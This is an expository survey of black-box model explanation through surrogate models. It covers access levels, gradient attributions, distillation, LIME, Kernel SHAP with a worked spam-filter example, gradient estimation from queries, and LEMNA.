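# Explaining and attacking black-box models through distilled surrogates

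## Black-box access, attribution and distillation

The owners of many machine-learning models, such as credit models and commercial chatbots, let others send inputs and read outputs but keep the weights (the numbers set in training that determine every output) private. One way to study such a model from outside is to send it many inputs, record the outputs, fit a second model to them, and examine that model instead. The model under study is the *target model*, written f, and the second model is the *surrogate*, written g. Researchers use surrogates to explain a target's outputs, and attackers use them to find inputs on which the target will fail.

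A mobile telephone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk. The dispute led to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The firm gave the customer a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but argued that a trade secret excused it from disclosing more. The Viennese court that referred the case thought the information she received was probably wrong, because her score indicated very good credit standing while the actual profiling had classed her as unable to afford the contract.

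The customer therefore knew some of her own data, one score and one decision. She could not find out which details had counted against her, or whether a different address would have changed the result. An expert in the case wanted the firm to hand over its formula, but the Court held that a complex formula alone is not an intelligible explanation. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), mentions the alternative of telling the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to what computer scientists call *attribution*, which gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to an output.

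### Levels of access

Someone who could submit invented applicants, identical except for the address, to the same system could have settled the question about the address by experiment. *Black-box access* is the ability only to send inputs to the target and read its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares it to an ordinary user's access to Google Search or ChatGPT. *White-box access* means access to the weights, and so to everything one can compute from them. Systems also differ in what they return for a query, which matters for every method of explanation.

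| What the user receives | Example | What the user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | "Refused" | Find inputs at which the decision flips; most small changes have no visible effect |
| Probabilities | "Refused, 0.60" | Measure the effect of small changes |
| Text only | A chatbot's written reply | Compare replies, after choosing some way to turn text into a number |
| Full weights | A downloadable open model | Compute exact rates of change and inspect the internal workings |

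Researchers draw the line between black-box and white-box access in different places. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, class sampling probabilities as "grey-box" information, and so do Cen and Alur. Researchers who build surrogates commonly treat these probabilities as part of the output, since an ordinary query returns them with the answer.

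Language-model APIs return *log-probabilities* less and less often. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to candidate next tokens (words or pieces of words). *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' models. Of the 710 endpoints that answered a trial prompt, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, and only for 5, 8 or 20 candidate tokens. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro offered log-probabilities but Gemini 3.0 Pro does not, and that Anthropic's Claude has never offered them. A user who receives only text can still estimate a probability by asking the same question many times and counting the replies, but must do so for each estimate.

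Researchers disagree about how much auditors can learn from queries. Cen and Alur want auditors to have at least black-box access, partly because evidence from queries is certain to be about the system being audited, though they accept that it cannot reveal a developer's intentions. Casper and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that there are too many possible inputs for any finite set of queries to support a guarantee without further assumptions, and that explanations based only on changing inputs and observing outputs often mislead about causes. They propose, among other things, "de facto white-box" access, which lets an auditor run computations on the developer's model without being able to copy its weights. Their objections apply fully to surrogates, because everything an investigator learns about f from the surrogate g originally came from queries.

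### The gradient as an attribution

In one kind of model the attributions lie open to view. A linear model computes

f(x) = w·x + b,

where x is the list of feature values, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and w·x is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, begin with this case. If the features are the pixels of an image and the output is a score for the class "dog", a pixel with a large weight matters a good deal to the score and a pixel with a weight near zero hardly matters.

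A deep network is far from linear. Near any one input x0, however, a smooth function lies close to its tangent, and the first-order Taylor expansion gives that tangent:

f(x) ≈ f(x0) + w·(x − x0), with w = ∇f(x0).

Here w is the *gradient* of f at x0, the vector of rates at which the output changes as each input feature changes slightly. Close to x0 the network behaves like a linear model with weights w, so the reasoning about linear models also applies there. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) had already defined the explanation of a single classification as a gradient. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature raises or lowers the probability of the class, and the absolute value shows how strongly.

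Suppose a credit model gives an applicant a 0.40 probability of acceptance. She earns €30,000 and has two missed payments, and the gradient at her data is 0.01 per thousand euros of income and −0.15 per missed payment. The expansion predicts a probability of about 0.45 if she earned €5,000 more, and about 0.55 if she had missed one payment fewer. The size of a gradient entry depends on the feature's units. If income were measured in single euros, its entry would be 0.00001 for the same model. Entries are comparable only when the features are on comparable scales.

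The gradient has other limits as an attribution. It describes only the immediate neighbourhood of x0, and a single missed payment may be too large a change for the tangent to approximate well. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) note in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that raw gradients are often unstable and noisy. Where a classifier is so confident that its probability stays constant, the gradient is zero even though the decision depended on something. A rate of change is also not quite the same as a contribution, and some methods multiply each entry by the feature's value to bring the two closer. The vector w also gives the direction in which a small change moves the output fastest, which an attacker needs to build an adversarial example (an input changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong).

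With white-box access, w is cheap. Simonyan and colleagues obtain a score for every pixel from a single pass of backpropagation, the procedure that works backwards through a network from the output and computes derivatives layer by layer. With black-box access this route is closed. What remains is to nudge one feature at a time by a small amount h and compute

[f(x0 + h·e_i) − f(x0)] / h,

where e_i stands for a change in feature i alone. That takes one query per feature plus one for the original input. A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels would need 50,177 queries for one explanation.

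The method also needs an output that changes measurably when the input changes slightly. If the target returns only labels, nearly every difference quotient is exactly zero, because the label stays constant except at the decision boundary, where it jumps. More queries of the same kind will not help. With text, the user cannot change a word by a small amount, only delete or replace it. A practical method therefore has to make larger changes to the input and combine the answers into something smoother, as fitting a second model does.

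### Distillation

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. In the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used a neural network only as a source of answers and built a readable decision tree from them. In 2006 Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil trained a compact network to reproduce the outputs of a large ensemble of models, and called this model compression. The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), in which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean credit Caruana's group with the strategy. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) lists "mimicking models" and "teacher-student models" among the other names in use. A *student* is a neural network used as a surrogate.

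Hinton and colleagues also explained why probabilities teach a student more than labels do. A network that recognises handwritten digits may give a certain 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. Both numbers are negligible as predictions, but together they show that this 2 looks more like a 3 than like a 7. To make such information count in training, they compute the probabilities at a raised *temperature* T:

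q_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T),

where z_i is the network's raw score for class i and T = 1 gives the ordinary probabilities. Raising T is equivalent to taking each ordinary probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 20 the relative weights of "2", "3" and "7" become roughly 1, 0.50 and 0.35, and the student can learn from all of them.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports that a large network made 67 errors on the test digits and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft outputs at a temperature of 20. In another trial, the researchers left every 3 out of the student's training examples, so it could learn what a 3 looks like only from the small probabilities the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits. It recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they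 corrected one constant that had made it too reluctant to answer "3".

An outsider who receives the complete list of a network's ordinary probabilities can convert them to a higher temperature without seeing its raw scores. A list cut off after 20 tokens omits the probabilities of the remaining tokens, and a label alone gives no probabilities.

Hinton and colleagues used distillation to get a model that needed little enough computation to serve a large number of users. A student built for deployment should give correct answers, and they found it helpful to train theirs partly on the true labels, so that it erred towards the correct answer where it could not match the large network. This tendency would be a defect in a surrogate meant to explain its target. If the target refuses creditworthy applicants from one district and the surrogate accepts them, an investigator studying the surrogate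 will miss the fact they most need to find. An explanatory surrogate should therefore be judged by its *fidelity*, which is how closely its outputs match the target's on a stated set of inputs. Craven and Shavlik had already reported fidelity separately from accuracy, as the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network agreed.

### The surrogate objective

Liu, Du and colleagues give a general form for fitting a surrogate around one input x0:

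minimise over g: L(f, g, x0) + α·C(g).

L is the error of g against f, C(g) is a penalty on the complexity of g, and the number α sets the exchange rate between them. Written out, L is usually a weighted sum over a set of query inputs z,

L = Σ_z π(z) · ℓ(f(z), g(z)),

in which ℓ measures the disagreement on one input and π(z) says how much that input counts. A *local* surrogate gives most weight to inputs near x0. LIME, the best-known method of this kind, does so with a linear g. A *global* surrogate covers all the inputs of interest, and x0 drops out of the formula.

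This objective uses only the target's outputs f(z), not its gradient or the true labels, so black-box access is enough. The penalty keeps the surrogate simple, since even a perfect copy of f would explain nothing if it were as hard to read as f. It may count the non-zero weights of a linear model or the nodes of a tree. The surrogate becomes unreadable if α is too small and too simple to match f accurately if α is too large.

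Every method then requires choosing which inputs to query, what kind of g to fit, and how to read attributions from g. In a small, complete example, Baehrens and colleagues targeted a nearest-neighbour classifier that separated the iris species *versicolor* from two others by the lengths and widths of their petals and sepals. The classifier assigned each flower to the class of the most similar known flowers and returned only labels.

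For queries they took the classifier's own training flowers and recorded the label it gave to each. For g they chose a Parzen window model, which estimates the probability of a class at a point x as the share of nearby flowers carrying that label, counting closer flowers more:

g_c(x) = Σ_{i in class c} k(x − x_i) / Σ_i k(x − x_i).

The function k is a bell curve, and Baehrens and colleagues set its width so that g disagreed with the target as seldom as possible. The best fit had 3% error. Unlike the classifier, g is smooth, so they could read attributions from its gradient. The gradients showed that smaller petals distinguish *Iris setosa* from *versicolor*, while larger petals distinguish *Iris virginica* from *versicolor*. A single ranking of features for the whole data set would have hidden that petal size counted in opposite directions for the two groups. The method works well with four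 features, but they warn that fitting g needs care when there are many.

Bhattacharya, Poorjam and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-free Post-hoc Explainability Using Distillation Aided Learnable Approach*, query an image classifier with copies of one picture, each with random segments blanked out. They train a student on the classifier's outputs, together with a second network that produces a mask marking the parts of the picture that matter. Training the second network requires gradients, which cannot pass through a black box, so the student supplies them. Craven and Shavlik needed no gradients because their student is a decision tree, whose tests a reader can follow directly.

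### Surrogates and proxies

Some investigators use a *proxy*, a ready-made model that stands in for the target without having been fitted to it, such as a small open language model used in place of a large closed one. The literature does not consistently distinguish the terms "proxy" and "surrogate". In *RoPE-LIME*, for example, Picov and Goru (2026) use a smaller open model to compute attributions for a fixed output from a closed model, and call the smaller model a "surrogate".

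A surrogate is fitted to the target's answers, and the remaining error measures how closely it matches them on the inputs queried. A proxy has no such measure, so its resemblance to the target is a hypothesis to test. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) accept a proxy for a task only if its explanations reach, on average, at least 90% of the fidelity of explanations computed from the target itself. They then use it only on inputs where both models give the same answer.

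They use proxies to reduce cost. They estimate that a single LIME explanation takes about 1,000 queries, so explaining 50 examples from OpenAI's GPT-4o would take 50,000 queries and cost more than $100. They report that proxies gave over 90% of the fidelity for about 11% of the cost, though the fidelity figure partly reflects their screen, which rejects proxies that fall below 90%. Their procedure uses both kinds of stand-in, because LIME fits a linear surrogate to the proxy. The resulting attribution can therefore be wrong because the linear model misdescribes the proxy or because the proxy differs from the target.

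## Linear surrogates for a single prediction

A linear g is the easiest surrogate to read because its weights are already attributions. One linear model rarely fits a complicated target over all its inputs, so researchers usually fit a local one for each prediction they want to explain.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains the target's output for an input x as follows.

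1. Split x into d parts that a person can recognise. In a text the parts are the distinct words. In an image they are *superpixels*, patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike.
2. Draw random masks. A mask z is a list of d zeros and ones, in which 1 keeps a part and 0 removes it. LIME first draws the number of parts to keep and then picks which ones.
3. Turn each mask back into an input by deleting the removed words or greying out the removed superpixels, and query the target. From here on, f(z) stands for the target's output on the input that mask z produces.
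4. Give each sample the weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the masked input and x. The number σ is the *width* of the neighbourhood.
5. Fit g(z) = b + w1·z1 + … + wd·zd by weighted least squares, which means choosing b and the weights w to minimise

Σ_z π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]²,

   while allowing at most K of the weights to differ from zero.
6. Report the non-zero weights as the attributions.

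The limit K serves as the complexity penalty. Explanations with up to K parts incur no penalty, and those with more are ruled out. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to exactly zero, and then refits the K weights by least squares. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction from Inception, a large image network, took about ten minutes.

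They also used LIME to expose a bad classifier, which sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the "Atheism" class. The classifier had learned a coincidental pattern in the data set, and the test score could not reveal this because the test posts had the same pattern.

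### A worked example

Suppose a spam filter receives an email containing the words "prize", "claim" and "today", and that its spam probability depends on which of them are present:

f(z) = 0.1 + 0.5·z1 + 0.1·z2 + 0.24·z1·z2·z3.

"Prize" adds 0.5 and "claim" adds 0.1, whatever else the email contains. "Today" has no effect by itself, but all three words together add a further 0.24. An investigator who does not know the formula can query all eight masks and fit a linear model to the results, giving each mask equal weight.

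| Words kept | Target f | Equally weighted fit g |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| prize | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| claim | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| today | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| prize, claim | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| prize, today | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| claim, today | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| all three | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Because all eight masks are included and count equally, a word's weight is the average of f over the four masks that keep the word minus the average over the four that remove it. For "prize" this is 0.71 − 0.15 = 0.56. The weight is 0.16 for "claim" and 0.06 for "today", and the constant is 0.04.

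These weights don't show the interaction between "today" and "prize". Deleting "today" from this email lowers the probability by 0.24, but deleting it from an email without "prize" changes nothing. A filter in which "today" always added 0.06 could produce the same explanation. The fit is also worst on the email it is supposed to explain, where it predicts 0.82 and the target gives 0.94.

LIME's weighting reduces that error. Suppose each removed word divides a sample's weight by four, so that the full email counts 64 times as much as the empty one. Then g's weights become 0.65, 0.25 and 0.15, and its prediction for the full email rises to 0.92. The fit far from the full email gets worse, and g now predicts a probability of −0.15 for the empty email. If the neighbourhood narrows further, g's weights approach 0.74, 0.34 and 0.24, the drops in f from deleting each word alone from the full email.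 These sum to 1.32, although deleting all three words lowers f by only 0.84, because each weight includes the whole of the shared 0.24.

### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, divides what a group earns together among its members. Applied to attributions, it gives part i the score

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ].

Here S runs over every set of parts that leaves out i, |S| is the number of parts in S, and f(S) is the output when the input keeps only those parts. The first bracket is the chance that exactly the parts in S come before i if the parts arrive in random order. The second is how much the output changes when i is added to S. The Shapley value of i is therefore its average contribution over all orders of arrival.

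In the spam example, "today" contributes 0.24 if it comes last and nothing otherwise. It comes last in a third of the orders, so its value is 0.08. "Prize" contributes 0.5 in every order and a further 0.24 when it comes last, so its value is 0.5 + 0.08 = 0.58. The value of "claim" is 0.18. The three values sum to 0.84, which is the difference between the model's outputs for the full email and the empty one.

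Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argue for Shapley values by listing three properties that an attribution should have. The constant and the scores should add up to f(x). A part that is absent from x should score zero. If the target changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before, whichever other parts are present, that part's score should not fall. They show that among explanations of the form g(z) = φ_0 + Σ φ_i·z_i, only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME's explanations also have this form, but its weighting does not generally yield Shapley values, and when it doesn't, the explanation breaks the first or third property. In the example, LIME's scores and constant add up to 0.92 instead of 0.94.

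Computing the formula directly takes 2^d different masks, over a million for 20 parts. Lundberg and Lee found that a weighted regression gives the same values. Their method, *Kernel SHAP*, drops LIME's penalty and replaces its weights with

π(z) = (d − 1) / [ (d choose k) · k · (d − k) ],

where k is the number of parts that z keeps and (d choose k) is the number of masks that keep k parts. For the empty and the full mask the formula divides by zero. That infinite weight forces g to equal f at both ends, and in practice the software builds the two conditions into the regression.

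Kernel SHAP's weights look odd beside LIME's because almost empty inputs count as much as almost complete ones. With ten parts, a mask that keeps either one or nine has weight 0.1, while a mask that keeps five has weight of about 0.0014. Kernel SHAP is therefore local only in the sense that it explains a single input.

A short calculation shows why these weights recover the Shapley values. In a least-squares fit, the difference φ_i − φ_j between the scores of parts i and j depends on comparing the masks that keep i without j with the masks that keep j without i. There are (d − 2 choose k − 1) masks of each kind that keep k parts. The kernel weight equals 1 / [d · (d − 2 choose k − 1)], so it cancels this count and gives every size k the same total influence. The difference between two Shapley values likewise averages f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S ∪ {j}) over the sets S of each size that contain neither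 part, then averages over the sizes. The regression therefore gets every difference between scores right, and the exact fit at the empty and full masks fixes the sum of the scores, which is enough to determine each one.

The example is small enough to check by hand. Keeping only "prize" gives 0.60 and keeping only "claim" gives 0.20, a gap of 0.40, and the gap is the same when "today" is also kept. "Claim" gives 0.10 more than "today", whether each is kept alone or with "prize". The only three numbers with these gaps and a sum of 0.84 are 0.58, 0.18 and 0.08. With three parts, the kernel gives all six middle masks the same weight, so these values differ from the equally weighted ones only because the fit must be exact at the two ends, where all or none of the words are kept.

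| Weighting of the masks | "prize" | "claim" | "today" | Full email (f = 0.94) | Empty email (f = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Divided by 4 per removed word | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.92 | −0.15 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.10 |

Every row comes from the same eight answers. Kernel SHAP matches the target when all three words are present and when none are, but it doesn't show the interaction because it splits the 0.24 equally among the words. A surrogate needs a different form, such as a tree, to show that the words act together.

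When an input has many parts, Kernel SHAP samples masks, and Lundberg and Lee report that it reaches similar accuracy with fewer queries than sampling the Shapley formula directly. The investigator must also decide what replaces a removed feature. Lundberg and Lee define the output for a mask as the target's expected output given the remaining features. In practice, they often approximate this expectation by filling the gaps with values from other data as if the features were independent, which can produce unrealistic inputs.

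### The link to gradients

Masks make large changes to an input. With numerical features an investigator can add small random noise instead, and the regression then estimates something close to the gradient. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, study this variant, which they call C-LIME. It draws inputs a from a normal distribution centred on x, with standard deviation σ in every feature, and fits an ordinary linear regression to the answers. It needs no closeness weights because most of the samples are close already. With enough samples, the weight on feature i settles at

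w_i = cov(f(a), a_i) / σ² = E[ ∂f/∂a_i ].

The first equality is the formula for a regression slope, the covariance of output and feature divided by the variance of the feature. The second is Stein's lemma, an identity for normal distributions. The right-hand side is the average of the gradient over noisy copies of x. SmoothGrad, a white-box method, computes the same average by backpropagation, but black-box access is also enough to obtain it, given sufficient queries.

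The regression slope can differ from the gradient at x. For f(x) = x³ and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the gradient at zero is zero, while the regression slope is 3σ². This difference is useful when a target returns only labels. Suppose a lender accepts everyone whose income exceeds a cut-off, and an applicant earns €2,000 too little. The gradient of the decision at her income is zero. If the noise has a standard deviation of €2,000, some noisy copies of her cross the cut-off, and the regression slope is about 0.12 per thousand euros, which is the rate at which the share of accepted copies grows with her income.

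More noise also makes explanations more stable. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the explanations of two nearby inputs differ by at most M/(2σ) times the distance between the inputs, where M is the largest gradient of f. Halving the noise doubles this limit. In their experiments, both methods converged with far fewer samples than the theory requires. SmoothGrad needed fewer than the regression, so a black-box user, who has no access to gradients, needs more queries.

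Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend the idea to eight popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient. They show that each one fits a linear model to f near x, and that the methods differ only in how they choose the nearby inputs and how they measure error. This explains why two sound methods can disagree about the same prediction. Han and colleagues also note that when f takes continuous inputs and g takes a mask of zeros and ones, g does not strictly approximate f, because the two functions have different inputs. For example, a LIME weight for a superpixel describes the effect of greying it out, but doesn't show what brightening it slightly would do.

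*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that for smooth models, LIME's weight for a superpixel resembles the sum of its pixels' *integrated gradients*. Integrated gradients is a white-box method that averages the model's gradient along a straight path from a blank input to x, then multiplies each pixel's average by the change in that pixel.

### What LIME converges to

LIME's weights vary from run to run because its masks are random, but they converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) began with a simplified version of LIME for tabular data and a linear target, and proved that each weight approaches the target's coefficient multiplied by a constant. Features that the target ignores therefore get a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise.

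The problem is that each feature has its own constant. For the target f(x) = 10·x1 − 10·x2, which ignores eight other features, LIME's weights were about 11.4 and −4.1. The two features matter equally to the target, but the weights make one look nearly three times as important. When Garreau and von Luxburg changed the width from 1 to 0.53, the second weight disappeared. They advise against reading much into the size of the weights.

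The constants arise from the way LIME cuts up numerical features. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), the same researchers analysed the default software. It divides the values of each feature into four bins holding a quarter of the data each. For a new sample it picks a bin at random for every feature and then a value within the bin. The mask records 1 where the sample falls in the same bin as x and 0 elsewhere. When the width is large, the weight on feature j approaches

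β_j = [p/(p − 1)] · ( E[ f | feature j in the same bin as x ] − E[ f ] ),

where p is the number of bins. This equals the target's average output when feature j lies in the same bin as x, minus its average output when it lies in any other bin.

The formula can give a feature a negative weight even when increasing it would help, which a user may not expect. Suppose a lender's model gives average acceptance probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in the four income bins. An applicant in the second bin gets an income weight of 0.4 − 0.53 = −0.13, and one in the third gets 0.6 − 0.47 = +0.13. More income helps both applicants, and the gradient would be positive for both. The weights differ in sign because LIME compares each applicant's present bin with the other bins rather than measuring the effect of a rise.

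The explanation also depends only on the bins, so two applicants whose features all fall in the same bins receive the same explanation, up to sampling noise, even if the target treats them differently. A difference of one euro can change the explanation completely if it moves an applicant across a bin boundary. LIME picks the bin for each feature independently, so its samples also ignore any correlation between features. Garreau and von Luxburg found misleading artefacts in the explanations of decision trees. For text, however, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives the corresponding limit and finds that LIME gives meaningful explanations for linear models and simple decision trees.

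### Estimating gradients without a surrogate

An investigator can also estimate a gradient from queries, without fitting a model. For small problems, changing one feature at a time is enough. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) describes a classifier that uses five features to detect malicious circuits in chip designs, so each explanation takes five extra queries. An explanation took 0.16 milliseconds, compared with 1.10 for SHAP. However, the classifier is an ensemble of decision trees, so its output is constant between the points where the trees split. Changing a feature by 0.01 can affect the output only if the change crosses one of those points.

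Images have too many pixels for this. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, change all of them at once with the *likelihood-ratio method*. They add random normal noise ε to the image n times and compute

ĝ = [1/(n·σ²)] · Σ f(x + ε)·ε.

The sum weights each noise pattern by the output it produces, so patterns that raise f count most. Its expected value is the smoothed gradient that C-LIME estimates. The regression also fits an intercept, which removes the constant part of f that would otherwise add noise to the sum.

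The estimate is correct on average but inaccurate in any single run. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the true gradient by cosine similarity, where 100% means the same direction and 0% means unrelated ones. The similarity was 11.4% after 10,000 queries and 20.5% after 100,000. The gradient has 150,528 entries, one for each colour value in the image, so even 100,000 queries is fewer than one per entry. Adding noise to one small block of the image at a time raised the similarity to as much as 38.5%.

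An estimated gradient can do well in the usual test of image explanations without closely matching the true gradient. In this *deletion test*, a program removes pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest and records how quickly the target's confidence falls, with a lower score being better. On ResNet-18, an image network, integrated gradients scored 11.9 when computed by backpropagation and 10.3 when built from estimated gradients. Zhang and colleagues credit the smoothing effect of the noise for the better score.

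The researchers also applied the method to GPT-Vision, OpenAI's image-reading chatbot, by scoring how close each written answer was in meaning to the correct answer. When asked to compare the speeds of two cars, the chatbot wrongly picked the left one, and the attributions also concentrated on the left car. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare this result with the true gradient, because that requires the model's weights.

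In *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, Cai and Wunder (2024) present GEEX, a method that combines estimated gradients with integration. Each query is a random point on the path from a baseline image to x, with random noise added. With enough queries, the attributions add up to f(x) minus the output for the baseline, much as Kernel SHAP's do. Cai and Wunder used 5,000 queries per explanation, whereas slightly changing each colour value separately in their largest images would have taken 268,204.

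Their deletion tests compare GEEX with white-box and black-box methods, including RISE, which averages random masks weighted by the model's output for each. Higher scores are better. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and ImageNet contains photographs. The last two columns both show ImageNet results and differ only in what replaces a deleted pixel.

| Method | Access | MNIST | ImageNet, blurred pixels | ImageNet, random values |
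|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | White-box | 0.943 | 0.881 | 0.916 |
| SmoothGrad | White-box | 0.884 | 0.378 | 0.856 |
| GEEX | Black-box | 0.947 | 0.795 | 0.906 |
| Estimated gradient alone | Black-box | 0.883 | 0.381 | 0.729 |
| RISE | Black-box | 0.910 | 0.766 | 0.870 |
| LIME | Black-box | 0.865 | 0.693 | 0.884 |
| Random order | None | 0.309 | 0.400 | 0.743 |

GEEX beat the other black-box methods throughout and matched integrated gradients on the digits. On photographs it trailed integrated gradients by 0.085 or 0.010, depending on what replaced the deleted pixels, and Cai and Wunder show the gap closing as the number of queries grows. Whether LIME or RISE scores better also depends on the replacement, so a single deletion score is weak evidence for ranking methods.

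The low scores for plain gradients are more informative. With blurred pixels, SmoothGrad did worse than deleting pixels in random order, even though it uses the target's true gradients. Cai and Wunder attribute this to saturation, which means that the gradient vanishes where the target is already confident. Integrating gradients along a path solves the problem because the path also includes points where the target is still undecided. Better gradient estimates would not solve it.

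### Where linear surrogates fail

The width of the neighbourhood has no correct value. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) measured how much LIME's surrogate differed from the target's probabilities. For a simple wine classifier with 13 input features, the root-mean-square error was 0.009 at a width of 0.1 and 0.652 at LIME's default width of ¾√13, or about 2.7. The error at the default width is larger than that of a surrogate that always output 0.5, which could be at most 0.5. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the default is not truly local.

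Much of that error came from the sampling. LIME draws samples from the whole range of the data and then gives distant ones less weight. LEMON also fits a linear model but samples only inside the neighbourhood, and its error at the same width was 0.303. A nonlinear surrogate fitted to the same kind of samples reduced the error only a little further, to 0.245.

A very small width doesn't work either. LIME's masks for numerical data show only whether a value shares a bin with x, so a narrow enough neighbourhood contains a single mask and leaves nothing to fit. Han and colleagues prove more generally that if a linear surrogate fits a non-linear target well in one neighbourhood, there is always another where its worst error is at least as large as that of the best linear fit to the whole target. They conclude that nobody can call an explanation the best without specifying the neighbourhood. *When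 Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds that common methods reveal nothing about f beyond the prediction itself unless the user can assume that f is simple or changes slowly.

The choice of parts limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". The colour belongs to the whole picture, so no set of superpixels accounts for it. Cai and Wunder point out that superpixel software cuts images along edges, which image networks rely on, so an important edge can be split between two parts. Bhattacharya and colleagues object that every pixel in a superpixel receives the same score, even if most of them matter little.

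Changing the parts can also change the score of a part that stays the same. If the investigator of the spam filter treats "claim today" as one phrase, "prize" and the phrase split the 0.24 two ways instead of three. The Shapley value of "prize" rises from 0.58 to 0.62, even though the filter and the email are unchanged. The phrase gets 0.22, less than the combined 0.26 its words had as separate parts. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) covers many LIME variants, including ones for graphs, time series and survival data, each of which needs its own choice of parts.

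Sampling noise is the easiest failure to detect, since the user only has to run the method again. Garreau and von Luxburg usually report 100 runs on the same input and recommend using as many samples as possible. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to noise because it gives distant samples little weight. But this weighting can leave few samples with much effect on the fit. With 30 superpixels, a typical random mask removes about 15, and if each removal divides the weight by four, that mask gets about a billionth of the intact image's weight. *GLIME* (2023) gives a number of samples that guarantees stable surrogate coefficients, and this number grows exponentially with both the number of parts and 1/σ². Because the guarantee covers the worst case, ordinary inputs may need far fewer samples.

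More queries reduce only sampling noise. The fits to the spam filter used every possible mask and so had no sampling noise, yet the equally weighted one still missed the target by 0.12 on the full email. Two runs can therefore agree and both be wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users the surrogate's error on the sampled inputs along with the explanation. Han and colleagues recommend measuring that error on samples not used in the fit, a precaution they had not found in any implementation of LIME.

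## Tree and neural surrogates for a single prediction

A tree or neural surrogate can represent the way "prize", "claim" and "today" act together in the spam filter, which no linear surrogate can. A linear model's weights are its attributions. With five hundred trees or a neural network, the investigator needs an extra step to compute the score of "prize" from the surrogate, using a method that suits its form.

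This step needs no further queries to the target f, because the investigator has white-box access to the surrogate g. But attributions that are exact for g are wrong for f to the extent that the two functions differ in ways that affect the attributions.

### Mixtures of linear models

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, tried to improve the fit without giving up readable weights. Their targets were a malware classifier and a network that finds where functions begin in compiled code. LEMNA blanks out random features of an input, as LIME does, but fits several linear models to the answers instead of one:

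y = Σ_k π_k · (β_k·x + ε_k).

Each component k has its own weights β_k, noise ε_k and share π_k of the mixture. Expectation–maximisation fits the mixture by assigning every sample to a component, refitting each component to its samples, and repeating both steps until the results barely change. The explanation consists of the largest weights in the component that best approximates the target near x.

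The shares π_k are constants, so the mixture's average prediction is still linear in x. Any advantage over LIME must come from the grouping, which fits the component near x without the samples that behave differently.

LEMNA also limits how much the weights of neighbouring features may differ, by requiring Σ_j |β_j − β_{j−1}| ≤ s within each component. This constraint, the *fused lasso*, favours runs of features over isolated ones. In a product review it picks out "not worth the price" where an ordinary linear fit might pick out only "not". In compiled code, LEMNA marked the padding just before a function as the main reason the network had detected a function start. Compilers insert that padding to align functions, and human analysts also use it to find where functions start.

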